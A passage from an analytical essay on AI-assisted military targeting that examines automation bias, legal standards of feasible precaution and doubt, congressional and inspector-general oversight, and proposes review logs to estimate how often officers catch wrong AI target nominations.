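The April doctrine has a new chapter on the future of targeting that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If a strike needs approval, an officer who runs out of time to check it can stop it by doing nothing, but if the officer only monitors, the strike goes ahead unless they object, as happened with Patriot in automatic mode. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a story NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be accurate, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter describes a possible future.

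A later order illustrates how a rule can make refusing harder than agreeing. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* covers a memo of 28 September 2026 on getting anti-drone equipment to troops. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and every rejected request needs a signed explanation. That is reasonable when slow paperwork could keep protective equipment from soldiers, and the memo does not cover strike approvals. But if a targeting staff copied the rule, an officer could approve a nomination with a click but would have to justify each refusal in writing.

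### International texts on automation bias

Two international texts, both quoted by Kahn and colleagues, name automation bias. The first is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, issued in 2023, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Under its training clause, states should ensure that people who use military AI, or approve its use, understand its limits well enough to judge its outputs in context and reduce the risk of automation bias.

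The clause covers "military AI capabilities" in general, so unlike Directive 3000.09, it clearly applies to an analyst using Maven. But the declaration is a political commitment that creates no legal duty. The clause also relies on training, and there is little evidence that training works. A state could train every analyst, report compliance, and never measure whether the analysts caught more errors afterward.

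The second text is a provisional draft from May 2025, produced in the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It asked states to "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The word "detect" makes this the more useful wording for an auditor, because a state cannot detect automation bias without testing its reviewers or studying their decisions. But the talks concern autonomous weapons, so the draft might not cover a system that only recommends targets, which the American directive also leaves out.

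Israel's stated rule on targeting is more specific about the individual analyst's work than any of these texts, because it requires an independent examination of each target. An inspector could check, for example, whether the analyst opened any evidence besides the software's output, but only if the military keeps review logs and lets the inspector see them.

### What the law means by "feasible" and "doubt"

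Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. States generally take "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances.

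AI can raise or lower this standard. If software can compare a target record with public maps in seconds, a staff that once lacked the time for this check can now make it, and a commander has less excuse for skipping it. But if the same software greatly increases the number of target nominations, the staff has less time for each one, and some checks stop being practicable.

The treaty does not settle whether a commander may use time pressure that the command itself created to justify forgoing further checks. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, that the story is about "how fast you choose to — or can afford not to — run with scissors". The word "feasible" can blur this distinction between chosen and forced speed. A staff that set its own pace has a much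 weaker claim that further checks were not feasible than a crew under missile attack does. According to Lyngaas, though, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions without explicitly limiting where in the targeting process they may use AI.

The treaty also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that this rule applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the duty to protect the commander's own troops. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, as revised in 2023, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

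None of these texts gives a percentage. In the earlier example of a territory with a million adults, only 36 per cent of the people the software flagged were combatants, which leaves doubt under any of these readings. An officer who saw a high score and did not know how rare combatants were might feel no doubt. The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them, so if a command keeps error rates from its officers, they can act in good faith on nominations that are mostly wrong. Telling officers the error rate is therefore part of making the rule on doubt work.

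Commands can also set the acceptable level of doubt themselves. Kahn and colleagues think the first reports that operators had only seconds to decide on Lavender's targets were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement. This claim appears in a footnote, relies on a single news report, and conflicts with what +972's sources described. It does fit the possibility that the decisive choice was to accept a certain error rate. If so, a lawyer would need that rate and the reasons for it more than a record of any one officer's review.

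Legal writers disagree about whether verification is the main problem. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) argues that the law tests proportionality strike by strike, so an army could carry out a thousand lawful strikes in a day and kill thousands of civilians. Shereshevsky shares the concern about scale and suggests two remedies. The law could presume that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or ban strikes that harm civilians unless the target is high-value. He acknowledges that "high-value" is hard to define, and that a stricter rule could encourage defenders to place their forces among civilians.

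Either remedy would limit how many civilians an army may kill while attacking a real target, but neither would help an officer recognise a false one. A stricter standard for AI-assisted strikes would also give staffs a reason to describe a strike as unassisted, and enforcing it would require a way to tell which strikes involved AI.

### What inspectors and legislators have been able to establish

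Militaries apparently cannot always tell whether AI was used in a strike. Hehir, who campaigns for binding rules on autonomous weapons, writes that when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it replied that it could not determine whether AI was used. Perhaps there were no logs, or perhaps there were logs but nobody could trace a piece of intelligence from the software to the strike order. The second problem occurred with the report on the Chinese ship's cargo, whose origin was lost when an analyst turned a chatbot's answer into an ordinary document.

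According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, the AI system Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in the war with Iran. An inspector who asked only whether AI was used could therefore barely distinguish one strike from another. The inspector would also need to know what Maven contributed to each strike and what the reviewer did with that contribution.

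In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the department's work on civilian harm. Oliverio reports that the review found this work had lost staff, a data platform had no funding, and a steering committee had stopped meeting. The losses included the people and systems that would keep reliable records of whom strikes killed. An auditor can identify many wrong approvals only by comparing target nominations with such records. The findings do not measure over-trust in AI.

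The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Such a rule might have led to a review of other old database entries after the strike on Minab. But it would take effect only once someone had recognised the harm. A commander who knew that finding civilian deaths would halt operations would have a reason not to look for them, so an outside body would have to decide when the rule applies.

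Congress has mostly asked questions. In March 2026, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth asking whether AI outputs were subject to human review, at what point, and whether a person had verified the school as a target (Common Dreams, *Question for Hegseth*, 2026). Questions about how many nominations reviewers rejected in the first week, and how long they spent on each, would have been harder to answer with a general assurance that people review everything.

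In September, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials again. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports their concern that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that this may have led to faulty operations. By November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn were setting out what legislators should still ask about AI targeting and protecting civilians (*Questions for Congress*, 2026).

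The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House of Representatives body with one co-chair from each party, held a hearing on 16 September. According to Oliverio, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The experiments and the reports from Gaza make that plausible. But the commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon or Palantir. None of the five was there to provide strike records, so the hearing was unlikely to establish how often human approval fails.

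The defence authorization act for the 2026 fiscal year provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways. The framework could produce the error rates that officers lack, but it would not show what reviewers do with a wrong output. This matters because a model that is fairly safe in a unit that checks its nominations can be dangerous in one that does not. Some senators want to go further and restrict how the Pentagon develops and uses AI, but *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) finds important gaps in these efforts to protect civilians.

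### Records that would reveal a catch rate

Directive 3000.09 repeats the Pentagon's principle that AI should be "traceable", with auditable methods, data sources and design documents. An auditor could use these to examine how engineers built a system, but would need other records to check how officers reviewed its outputs.

| Record | What an auditor could learn | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
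| The output as the officer saw it, with the time, score and model version | Which version made which errors | A screen rebuilt later may contain corrected data |
| The sources behind it, their dates, and which ones the officer opened | Whether the officer used evidence beyond the label | People can open a file without reading it |
| Review time and the number of files waiting | Whether officers catch fewer errors as the queue grows | A file may stay open during a coffee break |
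| Changes to the nomination | Errors that officers corrected without rejecting the target | Staff may log a serious correction as routine editing |
| Rejections, with reasons | Errors caught and sound nominations lost | Staff may let a doubtful nomination lapse without rejecting it |
| What later proved true | Which decisions were right | The truth is easier to establish for some targets than others |
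| The orders in force, including any accepted error rate | Whether officers departed from the command's standard | Verbal pressure leaves no trace |

With these records, an auditor could estimate the catch rate without reinvestigating every strike. Suppose a command receives 1,000 nominations in a month, approves 900 and rejects 100. A separate team re-examines all 100 rejections and finds that 40 were wrong nominations and 60 were sound. It also re-examines 180 of the approvals, chosen at random, and finds six wrong. Since it checked one approval in five, the best estimate is that 30 of the 900 were wrong. The officers therefore caught 40 of about 70 errors, or about 57 per cent, and wrongly rejected about 6 per cent of the sound nominations.

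With only six errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent. Combining several months would narrow that range if the software and the orders had not changed much over that time. The 280 re-examinations would take one person seven weeks at an hour each, which is a small workload for a command that approves 900 strikes a month. If the command had deleted its rejected nominations, the auditor would still find the six errors but could not calculate a catch rate.

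The second team needs evidence that the first reviewers lacked, such as newer images or reports from people at the site. Otherwise, it will report a catch rate that is too high.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. The instruction classes AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to functions that affect safety or security. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. The Pentagon could apply the same approach to targeting by labelling each AI-generated claim "unverified input" until a named person has checked it against its source.

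Commanders may object that detailed logs would be used as evidence against officers who made honest mistakes, and that officers would therefore record fewer doubts. The risk is real, especially for the column of reasons. The software can record most of the other items automatically, and an auditor measuring a unit's catch rate does not need officers' names. Those names would be needed after a suspected crime, so the rules would have to state in advance when investigators could obtain them.

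Secrecy is a weaker objection, because an enemy would learn little from one catch rate for a whole command over six months. An inspector general with the right clearances could examine the full records and publish that figure with its margin of error.
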